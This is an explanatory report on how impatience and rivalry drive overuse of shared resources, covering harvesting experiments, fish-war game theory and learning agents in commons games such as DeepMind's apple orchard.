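| Growth and exact stock | 25 | 87% | 10 / 15 |
| Growth only | 35 | 73% | 18 / 17 |
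| Exact stock only | 31 | 66% | 11 / 20 |
| Neither | 30 | 40% | 3 / 27 |

People in this experiment had no rivals and no reason to be impatient, but they knew neither the growth curve nor the exact stock. They lost 60% of what they could have earned, and nine in ten of them lost it because they harvested too little. On average, they left 932 units after the first harvest, when leaving 500 would have been best. A full stock hardly grows, so they saw almost no regrowth, and many seem to have concluded that the resource could sustain only small harvests.

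The opposite errors in the two experiments may be due to the different decisions people had to make. Moxnes's participants invested in boats, and a fleet that is too large keeps catching fish, or sits idle at a cost, long after the mistake is clear. Hey's participants had no fleet and could change their harvest freely each round, so they sacrificed little at any one time by starting cautiously. Still, three of them wiped out their stock within the first 19 rounds. All three knew the growth curve but not the exact stock, and each chose a harvest that was within the displayed stock figure but exceeded the real stock.

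## Two countries fishing one stock: what rivalry adds to impatience

When two countries fish the same stock, each catches some of the fish the other spares, so sparing fish benefits each country less than it would a sole owner. The standard model comes from *The Great Fish War* (Levhari and Mirman, 1980), written when there were many international disputes over fishing rights. Its formulas are simple enough to separate the effects of impatience and rivalry on the stock.

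### The fish war

Let x be the stock at the start of a year, on a scale where an unfished sea holds 1. The two countries take their catches, and the remainder, y, grows to y^a by the start of the next year, where a is a number between 0 and 1. With a = 0.5, a remainder of 0.25 doubles to 0.5, and a remainder of 0.01 grows tenfold to 0.1. Fishing costs nothing and the countries don't compete for buyers, so each affects the other only through the fish it removes.

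Each country's reward is the logarithm of its catch, so an extra ton is worth 1/c to a country that already catches c tons, and a year with no catch is infinitely bad. Both countries have the same discount factor γ.

The solution is a Markov-perfect equilibrium. Each country follows a rule that sets its catch based only on the current stock, not on past catches. Neither country can do better by changing its rule while the other keeps its own, and "perfect" means this holds from every possible stock, not only the starting one.

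### How much stays in the water

Under joint management the two countries fish as one owner. Let s be the share of the stock they leave, so that y = s·x. Leaving one more ton adds a·y^(a−1) tons to next year's stock, and the owner can catch exactly those extra tons next year without affecting any later year. This year's catch is (1−s)·x and next year's is (1−s)·y^a, so the last ton is worth the same in either year when

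1/((1−s)·x) = γ·a·y^(a−1) / ((1−s)·y^a), which simplifies to s = aγ.

If the countries are rivals and each takes a share h of the stock, one thing changes. The rival also catches more when the stock is larger, and takes a share h of the extra fish. Only 1−h of them remain for the country that spared them, so s = aγ(1−h). Since s = 1−2h, this gives

s = aγ/(2−aγ).

With n countries, the others take (n−1)h of the extra fish, and the same steps give s = aγ/(n−(n−1)aγ). The stock settles at s^(a/(1−a)), which equals s when a = 0.5.

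| Discount factor γ | Stock under joint management | Stock with two rivals | Stock with five rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| close to 1 | 0.500 | 0.333 | 0.167 |
| 0.95 | 0.475 | 0.311 | 0.153 |
| 0.5 | 0.250 | 0.143 | 0.063 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Patience raises the stock with or without rivals, and rivalry lowers it at every positive γ. At γ = 0 rivalry has no effect, because it works by reducing the value of next year's fish, and a myopic country already gives them no value. The users take the whole stock in the first year, whether it belongs to one country or five.

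Two rival countries with a discount factor of γ = 0.95 keep the same stock as a sole owner with γ = 0.62. The presence of a rival therefore raises the apparent discount rate from about 5% a year to about 61%. At γ = 0.95, rivalry reduces the stock by a third but the combined yearly catch by only 14%.

Amir and Nannerup (2000), in *Information Structure and the Tragedy of the Commons in Resource Extraction*, traced the loss to the rival's reaction. When each country in their model committed at the outset to a fixed catch for every future year, chosen in its own interest, the result was exactly the joint optimum. This is because a rival whose catch is fixed takes none of the fish that the other spares. Selfishness alone therefore does no damage in this model. Amir and Nannerup suggested that regulators could ask fleets for binding catch plans, which no single fleet would gain by breaking. They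 acknowledged that this works only if the stock is predictable and the fleets don't affect each other in other ways, such as through the price of fish, and few real fisheries meet these conditions.

### When a rival makes the difference between survival and extinction

The countries in the fish war never wipe out the stock unless γ is zero, mostly because the growth formula lets a nearly depleted stock recover at an almost unlimited percentage rate. Amir and Nannerup also considered a stock that grows by the same percentage each year whatever its size. A joint owner then leaves a share γ of the stock, and two rivals leave γ/(2−γ). If the discount rate is δ, the stock survives under a joint owner if it grows faster than δ, but under two rivals only if it grows faster than 2δ. (The paper prints the two growth factors the wrong way round.) At a discount rate of 5%, a stock that grows by 8% a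 year keeps growing under a joint owner but shrinks by about 2% a year under two rivals. With n rivals, the growth rate has to exceed nδ.

The same multiple, nδ, appears in the more general model in *Markov-Perfect Nash Equilibria in a Class of Resource Games* (Sorger, 1996; published in a journal in 1998). In this model, regrowth tapers off as the stock fills its habitat, and each of the n users has a maximum catch. If the stock is productive enough relative to nδ, there are infinitely many Markov-perfect equilibria in which it survives. In all of them the stock ends up below the level that a sole owner with a discount rate of nδ would keep, although in some it first stays close to the efficient level for a very long time.

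Sorger also worked out when a race to extinction, with everyone fishing at full capacity until nothing is left, is an equilibrium. If one user eases off while the others continue, the spared fish delay the collapse only by the short time the whole fleet needs to catch them, and the user gains only a little more fishing just before the end. With a large fleet the delay is very short, and an impatient user gives little weight to such a late gain. The race is therefore an equilibrium if the users are numerous enough, impatient enough or well enough equipped. It is always an equilibrium if the discount rate is at least as high as the growth rate of a very small stock.

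The same fishery can have equilibria in which the fish survive and one in which users race to catch them all. In Sorger's example, three users have a discount rate of 10% and boats that could together catch six times the maximum regrowth. The efficient stock is 45% of what the habitat can hold. In the equilibria that preserve the fish, the stock settles below 35%, while the race exhausts a full stock in about nine months, if time is in years. The users are equally patient in both cases, and only their expectations of each other change, much as on the lake once γ is above N/(N+1).

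### Rivals who leave too much

Rivals can also catch too little. Dutta and Sundaram (1993), in *The Tragedy of the Commons?*, gave an example in which countries that base their catch only on the current stock leave more fish than a joint owner would. They also proved that such countries always get lower payoffs than they could have had.

Countries with no memory can still punish overfishing, because a low stock is itself evidence of it and they can react to that. Suppose two countries fish a stock with a = 0.5 and γ = 0.95, and value their catch by the ton rather than by its logarithm. At a stock of 0.6 or more, they leave 0.36, which grows back to 0.6, and split the rest evenly. Below 0.6, each tries to take everything. Restraint at 0.6 gives each country 0.12 a year, which is worth 2.4 today, while a grab yields 0.48 once, so neither wants to break the rule. A joint owner would keep a stock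 of only 0.475 and catch slightly more every year, but neither country can fish the stock down to that level without setting off the grab. The arrangement is also fragile, because if disease pushed the stock below 0.6, the two countries would destroy it.

Jaakkola and Wagener (2020) found "trigger-like strategies" of this kind in a model of investment in a public good, with climate change as the example. Akao and Sorger (2012), in *On the sustainability of a common property resource*, proved that almost any path of a resource, sustainable or not, is a Markov-perfect equilibrium of some game with suitable preferences and a low enough discount factor. They also cite a model by Dockner and Nishimura in which rivals preserve a stock that a joint owner would run down to zero. So whether rivalry leads to depletion depends on what the users want, how the stock grows and which equilibrium they are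 in.

### Harvesters too small to matter

Dasgupta, Mitra and Sorger (2016), in *Harvesting the Commons*, studied a population so large that no single harvester has a noticeable effect on the stock. Each harvester pays a fixed cost per unit caught, and sparing a fish makes no difference to their own future. Everyone therefore catches the amount at which the benefit of one more unit equals its cost. The discount rate doesn't affect this decision, so a perfectly patient harvester takes as much as one with γ = 0.

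A stock that starts full declines to a stable level if the combined catch is no more than the maximum sustainable yield, and runs out in a finite time if the catch is any larger. In one of the paper's numerical settings, the threshold is a harvesting cost of 2. At a cost of 2.1 the stock settles at 65% of its maximum, and at 1.9 it is gone after about 15 units of time. Population growth has the same effect as cheaper harvesting, and a drought that reduces regrowth can also cause the stock to run out.

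Dasgupta and colleagues conclude that "myopia should not be used to explain unsustainable resource consumption" as long as a small stock can grow faster than people discount the future. This seems right about what people want, since a single owner with the same discount rate would preserve the stock. At costs above the dividing line, an owner starting with a full stock would change nothing, because the stock keeps up even when everyone catches as much as they want, so there is no user cost to ignore.

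### More populations, with no discounting

*The Tragedy of the Commons in Multi-Population Resource Games* (Vahmian and Paarporn, 2026) models the users as whole populations with leaders who set policy. One population is "responsible", meaning its policy rewards low consumption when the resource is scarce, well enough to sustain the resource if no other population used it. The others are "greedy". Everyone in them consumes heavily, and each leader chooses an extraction rate to maximise the population's long-run take. The leaders don't discount the future, so impatience cannot explain the results.

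As greedy populations multiply, the level of the resource depends on whether the responsible policy still rewards people for restraint near depletion when those around them are already restraining themselves. If it does, the entire responsible population can switch to low consumption. The greedy leaders extract only as much as that restraint can offset, because extracting more would destroy the resource and leave them with nothing. In the paper's example, a reward of 0.8 for such restraint keeps the resource at about 28% of its maximum however many greedy populations there are. With a reward of 0.2, the level falls at first and then stabilises at about 9%. If restraint is penalised instead, some of the responsible population free-ride on the restraint of the rest, and the resource falls towards zero as greedy populations multiply.

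These results cover only equilibria in which the resource survives for any given number of populations. Vahmian and Paarporn point out that there are also infinitely many in which it doesn't. If the other greedy populations already extract more than the responsible one can restore, no leader can save the resource by cutting back alone, so none has a reason to. The result is the same race that Sorger describes, even though these leaders are not impatient at all.

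### Countries with a memory

Cave (1987), in *Long-Term Competition in a Dynamic Game*, allowed the countries in the fish war to remember past catches. They can then agree to catch less, under the threat that if either takes more than its share, both will permanently return to fishing without an agreement. For a = 0.5, this threat sustains the joint optimum if γ is at least about 0.55. At lower positive values of γ it sustains some restraint, but less than the joint optimum requires, and at γ = 0 it sustains none. (Amir and Nannerup's version of the condition for sustaining the joint optimum has a misprinted sign.)

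This is an instance of the folk theorem, a family of results in game theory. Roughly, players who meet repeatedly and are patient enough can sustain any outcome that gives each of them more than the others could hold them down to as punishment. *Cooperation in the Commons with Unobservable Actions* describes a rich literature that extends this reasoning to shared resources when the threats are credible and certain other conditions hold.

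The theorem shows only that cooperation is possible. At γ = 0.95, two countries with a = 0.5 can sustain the jointly best stock of 0.475, but the fish war, with a stock of 0.311, is also an equilibrium, as are many outcomes in between. As on the lake, patience alone doesn't determine which one they reach.

Memory also helps only if countries can see what the others caught. Dasgupta and colleagues assume that checking another person's harvest costs a little, while the government publishes the size of the stock for free. No harvester then finds it worthwhile to check, so they all respond only to the size of the stock and cannot single out a cheat.

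## A game with a risk of collapse: how the discount factor changes what learning agents do

Users who cannot tell who took too much can still see the state of the resource. In *Caring for the future can turn tragedy into comedy*, Barfuss, Donges and colleagues (2020) asked whether this information is enough for cooperation when overuse risks a sudden collapse. The agents in their game do not remember past actions, so they cannot use the threats that sustain agreements between countries. Each agent maximises only its own discounted reward.

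### The rules

The game is a Markov game in which the environment is either prosperous or degraded, with no gradual decline in between. In the prosperous state, each of N agents chooses at every step to cooperate or defect. In the climate example that motivated the model, cooperating means cutting emissions and defecting means carrying on as usual.

Cooperating costs an agent c. The game multiplies every contribution by a factor f and divides the result equally among all N agents, whether or not they contributed. If k of them cooperate and the environment stays prosperous, the rewards are

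- f·c·k/N − c for a cooperator,
- f·c·k/N for a defector.

Because f is greater than 1 but less than N, the group as a whole gets back more than an agent contributes, but that agent gets back less than it contributed.

Each defector also adds to the risk of collapse. If everyone defects, the environment degrades in that step with probability q, which Barfuss and colleagues call the collapse leverage. If only some defect, the probability is q times their share of the group. Once the environment has degraded, the agents' actions have no effect, and it recovers with a fixed small probability at each step. Every agent receives m, a negative number, in each step from the collapse through the recovery.

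The illustration in *Supplementary Information for Collective Cooperative Intelligence* (Barfuss, 2024) has two agents. Cooperating costs c = 5, and the multiplier f is 1.2. While the environment stays prosperous, two cooperators get 1 each, two defectors get 0 each, and a defector paired with a cooperator gets 3 while the cooperator gets −2. The parameter q is 0.2, so a lone defector causes a collapse with probability 0.1 per step, and two defectors with probability 0.2. The payoff in the degraded state is m = −5 per step. The chance of recovery is 1% per step, so the damage lasts 100 steps on average.

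### Two thresholds

The thresholds below were calculated for this report from those rules, as were the other worked numbers in this section unless a source is named.

If one agent defects and the other cooperates, the defector gets an immediate reward of 3 with probability 0.9 and −5 with probability 0.1, an average of 2.2. The other three cases work the same way.

| Average reward in the current step | Other cooperates | Other defects |
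|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 1.0 | −2.3 |
| Agent defects | 2.2 | −1.0 |

Defecting brings 1.2 more immediate reward if the other agent cooperates and 1.3 more if the other defects, so an agent with γ = 0 always defects. In both cases, defecting also raises the chance of collapse by 0.1. How much this harms the agent depends on how much better the prosperous state is than the degraded one.

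Let V be the discounted value of being in the prosperous state and W the value of being in the degraded one. Suppose both agents cooperate whenever they can. Then

V = 1 + γV,

W = −5 + γ(0.99W + 0.01V).

Subtracting the second line from the first gives V − W = 6 + 0.99γ(V − W), so

V − W = 6/(1 − 0.99γ).

An agent that defects once gains 1.2 now and loses 0.1·γ·(V − W) in expected future reward. Cooperation holds if the loss is at least as large as the gain:

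0.6γ/(1 − 0.99γ) ≥ 1.2, which gives γ ≥ 1.2/1.788 ≈ 0.671.

If defecting once doesn't benefit an agent, defecting for longer doesn't either, so this is the full condition for mutual cooperation to be stable.

Now suppose both agents defect. The prosperous state is worth less, because it pays −1 on average and lasts only five steps on average:

V = −1 + γ(0.8V + 0.2W).

The equation for W stays the same, and subtracting it gives V − W = 4/(1 − 0.79γ). An agent that switches to cooperating gives up 1.3 now and lowers the chance of collapse by 0.1. That is worthwhile if

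0.4γ/(1 − 0.79γ) ≥ 1.3, which gives γ ≥ 1.3/1.427 ≈ 0.911.

| γ | Future loss from defecting if the other cooperates (gain now: 1.2) | Future loss from defecting if the other defects (gain now: 1.3) | Stable behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | both defect |
| 0.5 | 0.59 | 0.33 | both defect |
| 0.75 | 1.75 | 0.74 | both cooperate, or both defect |
| 0.95 | 9.58 | 1.52 | both cooperate |

When the discount factor is below 0.671, the game is a tragedy of the commons, in which defecting is best whatever the other agent does. Between 0.671 and 0.911, it is a coordination game, in which each agent does best by matching the other. Above 0.911, cooperating is best whatever the other agent does, which Barfuss and colleagues call a comedy of the commons. This does not happen at the lake from the first section, where a user who expects the others to take everything never gains by holding back.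 In this game, an agent that cooperates while the other defects still halves the risk of collapse.

Short-sightedness alone does not ruin the environment in this game. A single manager who controlled both agents and cared only about the current step would make both cooperate, for a total reward of 2. Having one defect would bring a total of −0.1, and having both defect would bring −2. So at γ = 0 the agents ruin the environment because they are both myopic and rivals. In the illustration, removing the rivalry or making the agents patient enough would prevent this.

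### How learning agents get there

So far the agents have known the rules and calculated. A reinforcement learner starts without that knowledge and keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the discounted reward that follows from taking action a in state s. After each step it compares the estimate with what happened and moves it part of the way:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α·[r + γ·V(s′) − Q(s, a)].

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the new state, V(s′) is the agent's current estimate of that state's value, and α is the learning rate. The bracketed term is the temporal-difference error, the gap between two estimates made one step apart. By spending time in the degraded state, the agent learns to give it a low value, and then learns to give low values to the actions that lead to it. It does this without planning a hundred steps ahead.

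Suppose γ = 0.75, the partner always cooperates, and the agent's state values are already accurate, with V = 4 and W = −19.3. If the agent defects and the environment does not collapse, the target for its estimate is 3 + 0.75·4 = 6. If the environment collapses, the target is −5 + 0.75·(−19.3) ≈ −19.5. With nine good outcomes for every collapse, these targets average 3.45, which is below the 4 for cooperating, so the agent learns to cooperate. At γ = 0, the targets are 3 and −5, which average 2.2, compared with 1 for cooperating, so the agent learns to defect, however many collapses it experiences.

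Versions of the rule differ in how they estimate the value of the next state. The 2020 paper used actor-critic learning, according to Stockholm Resilience Centre's *Collaboration in uncertain times can turn tragedy into comedy* (2020). In that version the agent stores its action probabilities separately from its value estimates and raises the probability of actions that turn out well. Barfuss and his co-authors also remove the noise by having their simulated agents update on the average over all possible outcomes instead of one outcome at a time, as if each had a perfect model of the environment and of the other agent's current behaviour. This makes the learning fast and repeatable, but it also means the agents don't have to learn about rare disasters from only a few examples.

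In *Collective cooperative intelligence*, Barfuss, Flack and colleagues (2025) ran such learners on the illustrative game from 250 random starting points at each discount factor. All pairs ended up defecting below γ ≈ 0.7 and cooperating above about 0.85. Between those values, some pairs defected and others cooperated.

The upper limit is noticeably lower than the exact 0.911, probably mostly because the learners explore. They choose the better-looking action more often, but when two actions look almost equally good, they choose both fairly often. With the exploration setting in the code for *Learning dynamics* (Barfuss, 2024), an agent at γ = 0.83 whose partner always defects would still cooperate about one time in twenty. That makes the prosperous state slightly more valuable to the partner, who then cooperates more as well, and both agents move away from mutual defection. At γ = 0.82,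 cooperation stops rising at about 6%.

### Why the start decides in the middle band

At γ = 0.75, cooperating beats defecting by 0.55 against a reliable cooperator and loses to it by 0.56 against a reliable defector. Each agent therefore learns to do more of what the other is already doing. If both start with the same probability of cooperating and exploration is negligible, they drift towards full cooperation when that probability is above about 0.61 and towards full defection when it is below.

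When two agents start with different probabilities of cooperating, each affects what the other learns. In one set of runs at γ = 0.75, Barfuss started one agent at a cooperation probability of 0.95 and varied the other's. The pair ended in full cooperation if the second agent started above about 0.1897 and in full defection if it started just below that. Near this threshold, the agents seemed to settle for a while on a mixture of cooperation and defection before moving to one extreme. The range of starting probabilities that led to cooperation widened with a higher γ, a more severe collapse or a more likely one.

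Whether the agents cooperate also depends on earlier values of γ. Barfuss, Flack and colleagues raised γ slowly while the agents went on learning, and the pair switched from defection to cooperation at about 0.83. When the researchers lowered it again, cooperation lasted until about 0.70. An observer who saw one pair cooperating and another defecting at γ = 0.75 might conclude that the defecting pair cared less about the future, when only their histories differed.

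That result depends partly on removing the noise. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to cooperate in a changing world*, simulated agents that learn from finite batches of experience in similar two-state games. Chance variation in those batches can move a pair of agents out of mutual defection even where defection is stable, and this happens faster with smaller batches. So for real learning programs, the starting point may affect only how long they spend defecting.

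### Timescales and the cost of collapse

The 2020 paper found that the agents' concern for the future determines which kind of game they face when the collapse is severe enough and distant enough in time. The collapse has to be distant because even agents with no concern for the future respond to damage that arrives within the current step. If q in the illustration were 0.6 instead of 0.2, the average loss within that step would outweigh the temptation to defect, and two agents with γ = 0 would cooperate.

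Agents need much more patience to cooperate when the collapse is further away. In *Dynamic Interactions* (Barfuss, 2024), each step is a year, the collapse arrives after about 50 years under current policies, and recovery takes about 10,000 years. With c, f and m as before, the two thresholds rise to about 0.970 and 0.995, equivalent to discount rates of 3.1% and 0.5% a year. Agents who discount at an ordinary 5% would defect, even though the collapse they risk is practically permanent.

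The size of the cost also matters, and it can determine whether the comedy occurs at all. With those yearly figures, if a collapse costs each agent less than about 4 a year, mutual defection stays stable at every γ below 1. However patient an agent is, it gains too little by protecting an environment that its partner will probably ruin anyway. Mutual cooperation can also be stable in that case, but the agents have to learn it rather than mutual defection.

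Patience may also fail to help when the environment recovers quickly. In the original illustration, defecting is always the better choice if the probability of recovery is above 0.5 per step. The damage then lasts less than two steps on average, so a patient agent has little future loss to weigh. The 2020 paper reports that under some conditions even strong concern for the future does not prevent the tragedy, and these calculations show two ways this can happen.

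Agents' behaviour depends on the cost they expect from a collapse. Suppose two agents both have γ = 0.8, but one expects a collapse to cost 5 per step and the other expects it to cost 1. The agent who expects 1 defects. The agent who expects 5 would cooperate with a cooperator, but at this discount factor its best reply to a defector is to defect. Cooperation fails because the agents don't share a belief about the cost, even though they are equally patient. Barfuss and colleagues suggest that this kind of disagreement helps explain why polarised beliefs about climate change can threaten global agreements.

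### Adding more agents

The thresholds rise quickly as the number of agents grows, because each agent contributes less to the risk. With the other parameters of the illustration unchanged, mutual cooperation needs a γ of at least 0.94 among five agents, 0.98 among ten and 0.997 among twenty. With 26 or more, no discount factor below 1 is high enough. The comedy disappears with just three agents, because mutual defection is then stable at every γ.

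A larger loss from collapse can make up for this. The 2020 paper found that in large groups, the loss at which the game changes character grows in proportion to the number of agents, and that the ratio between the two does not depend on f. In a large group, a defector saves almost all of c, since its own contribution would have returned only f·c/N to it, but it adds only q/N to the probability of collapse. This added risk shrinks as N grows while the saving stays near c, so the loss has to grow with N to balance them. At γ = 0.99, a hundred agents with the illustration's other parameters would each have to expect to lose about 48 per step from a collapse.

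Geng and colleagues found a stricter limit in a game where the environment recovers as soon as everyone in the group cooperates. Their multipliers are r_A in the prosperous state and r_B in the degraded one, and the probability of degradation equals the share of defectors. Learners can sustain cooperation in both states if the group size k satisfies

k < r_A + γ(r_A − r_B),

provided that γ(r_A − r_B) is at least 1. The left-hand threat is simple to trace. A lone defector in the prosperous state saves c(1 − r_A/k) now and, with probability 1/k, loses c(r_A − r_B) one step later, after which the others' cooperation and its own have repaired the damage. If r_A = 3 and r_B = 1.2, groups of four can cooperate at γ = 0.9, and groups of five cannot at any γ. Patience adds less than two members to the largest group that works, because the loss it gives weight to lasts for one step only.

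### When restraint brings no immediate benefit to others

In the original game, a cooperator immediately helps the others and also protects the environment. *Ecologically-mediated collective action in commons with tipping elements* (Barfuss, Donges and Bethge, 2024) removes the immediate help. *Ex*, an exercise from Barfuss's course, sets out the model. Each of two agents chooses between conserving the resource and using it more intensively for a higher reward. Neither agent's choice affects the other's immediate benefit, so they affect each other only through the probability of collapse, which works as before.

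This game is closer to a fishery, and here short-sightedness is enough to cause the damage. Suppose the reward is 1 for intensive use, 0.5 for conserving and 0 in the degraded state, with a collapse leverage of 0.2 and a recovery probability of 0.1. At γ = 0, two agents that both use the environment intensively average 0.8 each in the current step, against 0.5 each if both conserve, so a myopic manager of both agents would also choose intensive use. Of these two options, joint conservation is better above γ ≈ 0.81. But it is stable only above about 0.98, because an agent that switches to intensive use alone bears only half the resulting loss. Between those values, neither agent conserves, although both would be better off if they both did.

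In this example, a user does not gain by conserving alone at any γ. If recovery takes ten times as long, a user gains by conserving alone when γ is above about 0.98, and joint conservation is stable from about 0.90. Slower recovery gives patient users a stronger reason to conserve, while a myopic user takes the same amount in both cases.

Barfuss and colleagues conclude that tipping points can create incentives for conservation without any direct social interaction, but can also create incentives against conservation. They predict social tipping points, beyond which cooperation sustains itself. Barfuss, Donges and colleagues, including Simon Levin, a co-author of the 2020 paper, continue this work in *Natural tipping dynamics as catalysts of human cooperation* (2026).

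### Testing the thresholds on people

The evidence for these thresholds comes from mathematics and simulations. The 2020 paper called for experiments, and the 2025 one still listed behavioural experiments and field observations as ways to check such theories. Experimenters can't set people's patience as they can set a simulated agent's, but they could approximate it by ending the game after each round with a fixed probability, which works like the fisher's risk of losing the licence. For a purely self-interested player, a 25% chance of stopping corresponds to γ = 0.75. The model predicts that pairs would mostly defect at a 40% chance of stopping and cooperate at 5%, even with no communication and no record of who did what. At 25%, their early choices should decide the outcome.

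People might depart from this for reasons unrelated to patience. They may cooperate out of fairness, or defect because they misjudge the risk, as many of the managers in Moxnes's experiments misjudged regrowth. *Deterministic dynamics of distributional multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2026) raises the possibility that optimism and pessimism also matter. Optimists may trust a partner more easily, while pessimists may take more care to avoid the collapse, and the paper leaves open which effect is stronger. A laboratory version would also need a faster recovery or separate practice games. With the published numbers, a group that triggered a collapse would wait 100 rounds on average for a second chance, so most participants would learn the consequences of defection too late to use the lesson.

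## Deep reinforcement learning agents harvesting apples: depletion without a zero discount factor

A deep reinforcement learning agent uses a neural network to estimate the value of its actions from an image of its surroundings, and it learns about regrowth only by finding apples that have grown back. Its task is harder than that of the learners in the two-state game, who had only two situations to tell apart and whose updates averaged over all possible outcomes. In *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017) at the AI company DeepMind put a group of such agents in a shared orchard. The agents gave future rewards considerable weight but still harvested the apples until none were left.

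### The commons game

The game takes place on a grid. At each step an agent can move, turn, stand still or fire a beam. It receives a reward of 1 for each apple it collects and no other rewards. The probability that an empty spot grows a new apple depends on how many apples are within two squares of it.

| Apples nearby | Chance of regrowth per step |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 1 or 2 | 1% |
| 3 or 4 | 5% |
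| more than 4 | 10% |

A patch picked bare therefore stays bare until the orchard resets at the end of the episode, after 1,000 steps. An agent hit by the beam is out of the game for 25 steps. Firing the beam earns no direct reward and takes time the agent could have spent picking.

Each agent learned separately with a deep Q-network, a neural network that estimates Q(s, a), using much the same update rule as in the two-state game. The discount factor was 0.99.

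As a control, Perolat and colleagues trained one agent alone. It learned to harvest sustainably and came close to the best possible route, as expected of a sole owner who keeps the benefit of every apple spared. The control used a much smaller map than the group experiment, so the two are not perfectly comparable. A single agent could not have picked all the apples on the large map. On the small one, an agent acting at random sometimes did, so the trained agent had to learn restraint.

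### Three phases of learning

On the large map, with many agents, learning went through three phases. For roughly the first 900 episodes, the agents wandered, picked the apples they came across and left many unpicked. They tried the beam, gained nothing from it and soon used it less. Then they became good at finding dense clusters of apples, and from about episode 900 they stripped the orchard in every episode. At the low point, near episode 1,500, they collected less than half as many apples as at the start of training, when they had acted at random, and the last apple was gone about halfway through the episode. Later in training, the harvest recovered and eventually slightly exceeded its original level.

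The agents stripped the orchard even though they maximised a discounted long-run return with an effective horizon of 100 steps. The same discount factor was high enough for the lone agent to conserve apples. Fully myopic agents, with γ = 0, would probably have stripped the orchard too.

A rough calculation shows how both results can follow from γ = 0.99. Take a patch with one apple left and six empty spots, all within two squares of it. Picking the last apple gives a reward of 1 and permanently stops regrowth in the patch. Leaving it and picking each new apple as it appears yields an average of 0.06 apples a step, which has a discounted value of 0.06·γ/(1−γ). A lone agent should therefore spare the last apple if γ is above about 0.943. If twelve agents split the new apples evenly, the threshold rises to about 0.995. At γ = 0.99, the future apples are worth 5.9 to a lone agent and 0.5 to each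 of the twelve.

The calculation leaves out walking time and the faster regrowth of a fuller patch, so its exact thresholds are unreliable. As on the lake, a discount factor that is high enough for one user can be too low for several.

### Recovery through exclusion

The apples recovered because the agents began fighting, not because they learned restraint. When apples became very scarce, some agents discovered that hitting a rival with the beam left more for themselves. They then began to do this when apples were less scarce, and the fighting spread. Each hit removed an agent from the orchard for 25 steps, so fewer agents were picking at any one time and the apples had time to grow back. The healthy orchard alone might have suggested that the agents had become more patient, but their discount factor had never changed.

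Perolat and colleagues also trained agents without the beam. These agents harvested much less sustainably and often ran out of apples before the episode ended.

In another experiment, only one of the twelve agents could fire. It took over a small part of the map, kept the others out and harvested sustainably there. The other eleven generally depleted the rest of the map. The armed agent also earned a higher return than the others. It had turned part of the commons into private property, which gave it a sole owner's reason to conserve.

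This solution has drawbacks. Late in training, an agent did better by using the beam whatever the others did, but the group collected the most apples when seven of its members did not use it. On maps with walled regions, where it was easier to keep others out, the first agent to learn to do this could take most of the apples for a long time.

### Foresight without a model

The lone agent conserved apples without any formula for regrowth. Like the learners in the two-state game, it relied on learned values instead of planning far ahead. When one apple is left in the patch, picking it gives 1 now and nothing later. Waiting gives 0 now plus 0.99 times the value of the living patch one step later, which is 6, so waiting is worth 5.94. The agent looks only one step ahead, but the value of the next state includes the rewards that come after it. A strictly myopic agent would multiply that 6 by zero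 and pick the last apple.

Programs that plan with a model can use the same shortcut. *Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a planner that adds up the rewards of a few simulated steps, then adds a learned estimate of the rewards after them. In one test, planning five steps ahead did substantially better than planning one step ahead, while planning nine steps ahead eventually did no better than five. A learned estimate can therefore replace much of a long look-ahead. It probably works less well after a single step because errors in the estimate then matter more.

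Many learning programs also train on truncated returns, which combine a few actual rewards with an estimate of later rewards. If the estimate is missing or badly wrong, the agent acts as if its horizon ended after those few steps, whatever its γ.

### How training can shorten a long horizon

The discount factor sets the weight of later rewards, but an agent can only weigh consequences it has learned about. Apples stayed plentiful for the first 900 episodes, so the agents had little experience of a bare orchard and no good estimate of its low value.

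Delayed effects are also hard to trace. If an agent picks an apple and the number of apples near an empty spot falls from three to two, the average wait for regrowth at that spot rises from 20 steps to 100. By the time an apple regrows, the agent may have moved on, or a rival may have picked the new apple. The agent is therefore rewarded immediately for picking an apple, but little in its experience links that action to the apples missing later.

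Short episodes make this worse. A spot with a 1% chance of regrowing per step has only about an 18% chance of regrowing within 20 steps, so an agent trained in 20-step episodes would rarely be rewarded for restraint. Episode length is unlikely to explain the collapse in the commons game, however. The agents had stripped the orchard with about half the episode left, and at γ = 0.99 a reward 500 steps away has less than 1% of its full weight.

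Agents may also never try restraint for long enough, or in large enough numbers, to learn that it works. Late in training, each agent in the commons game chose a random action one time in ten. The chance that twelve agents all act randomly in the same step is one in a trillion, and they would have to try restraint for many steps to learn anything useful from it. Discounting can also discourage exploration. In *Expected Free Energy as Belief-Dependent Utility for rho-POMDPs*, valuing information as well as reward gave no advantage at γ = 0.9, but at γ = 0.99 it raised the success rate by 22 percentage points in one task and 7 in another.

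The learning method can matter as much as the discount factor. In *Why Study Emergent Behavior When You Can Regulate It?*, Caftory, Zemach and colleagues (2026) reproduced the collapse and recovery with deep Q-networks, though in a single run. They then trained agents with PPO, a widely used method that learns only from an agent's most recent behaviour. These agents also had γ = 0.99 but kept stripping the orchard however long they trained. Caftory and colleagues suggest that once all the agents are greedy, they collect only experience of greedy play. A deep Q-network stores older experience and keeps learning from it, which may help it move away from greedy play.

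Finally, the other agents are learning at the same time. An agent may learn that an apple it spares is usually still there later, which may be true while its neighbours still harvest poorly. Once they improve, the estimate is out of date. This makes learning harder, but as on the lake, taking the apple is not a mistake if another agent is about to take it.

Two other studies help to separate poor learning from rivalry. In *Improved Cooperation by Exploiting a Common Signal*, Danassis, Erden and Faltings (2021) simulated fisheries with up to 64 learning agents that could see only their own past actions and rewards. In some versions the agents could also see a repeating number unrelated to the fish, like a calendar date, which they could use to take turns or let the stock rest. The signal raised total earnings by an average of 258% and widened by 46% the range of conditions in which the fishery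 lasted. It changed neither how the agents were rewarded nor the number of rivals, so rivalry alone could not explain the earlier failures. However, besides helping the agents learn, the signal made new joint strategies possible.

Danassis and colleagues also calculated that a large enough stock survives even if every agent always fishes at full effort, as myopic agents would, although catches may stay poor.

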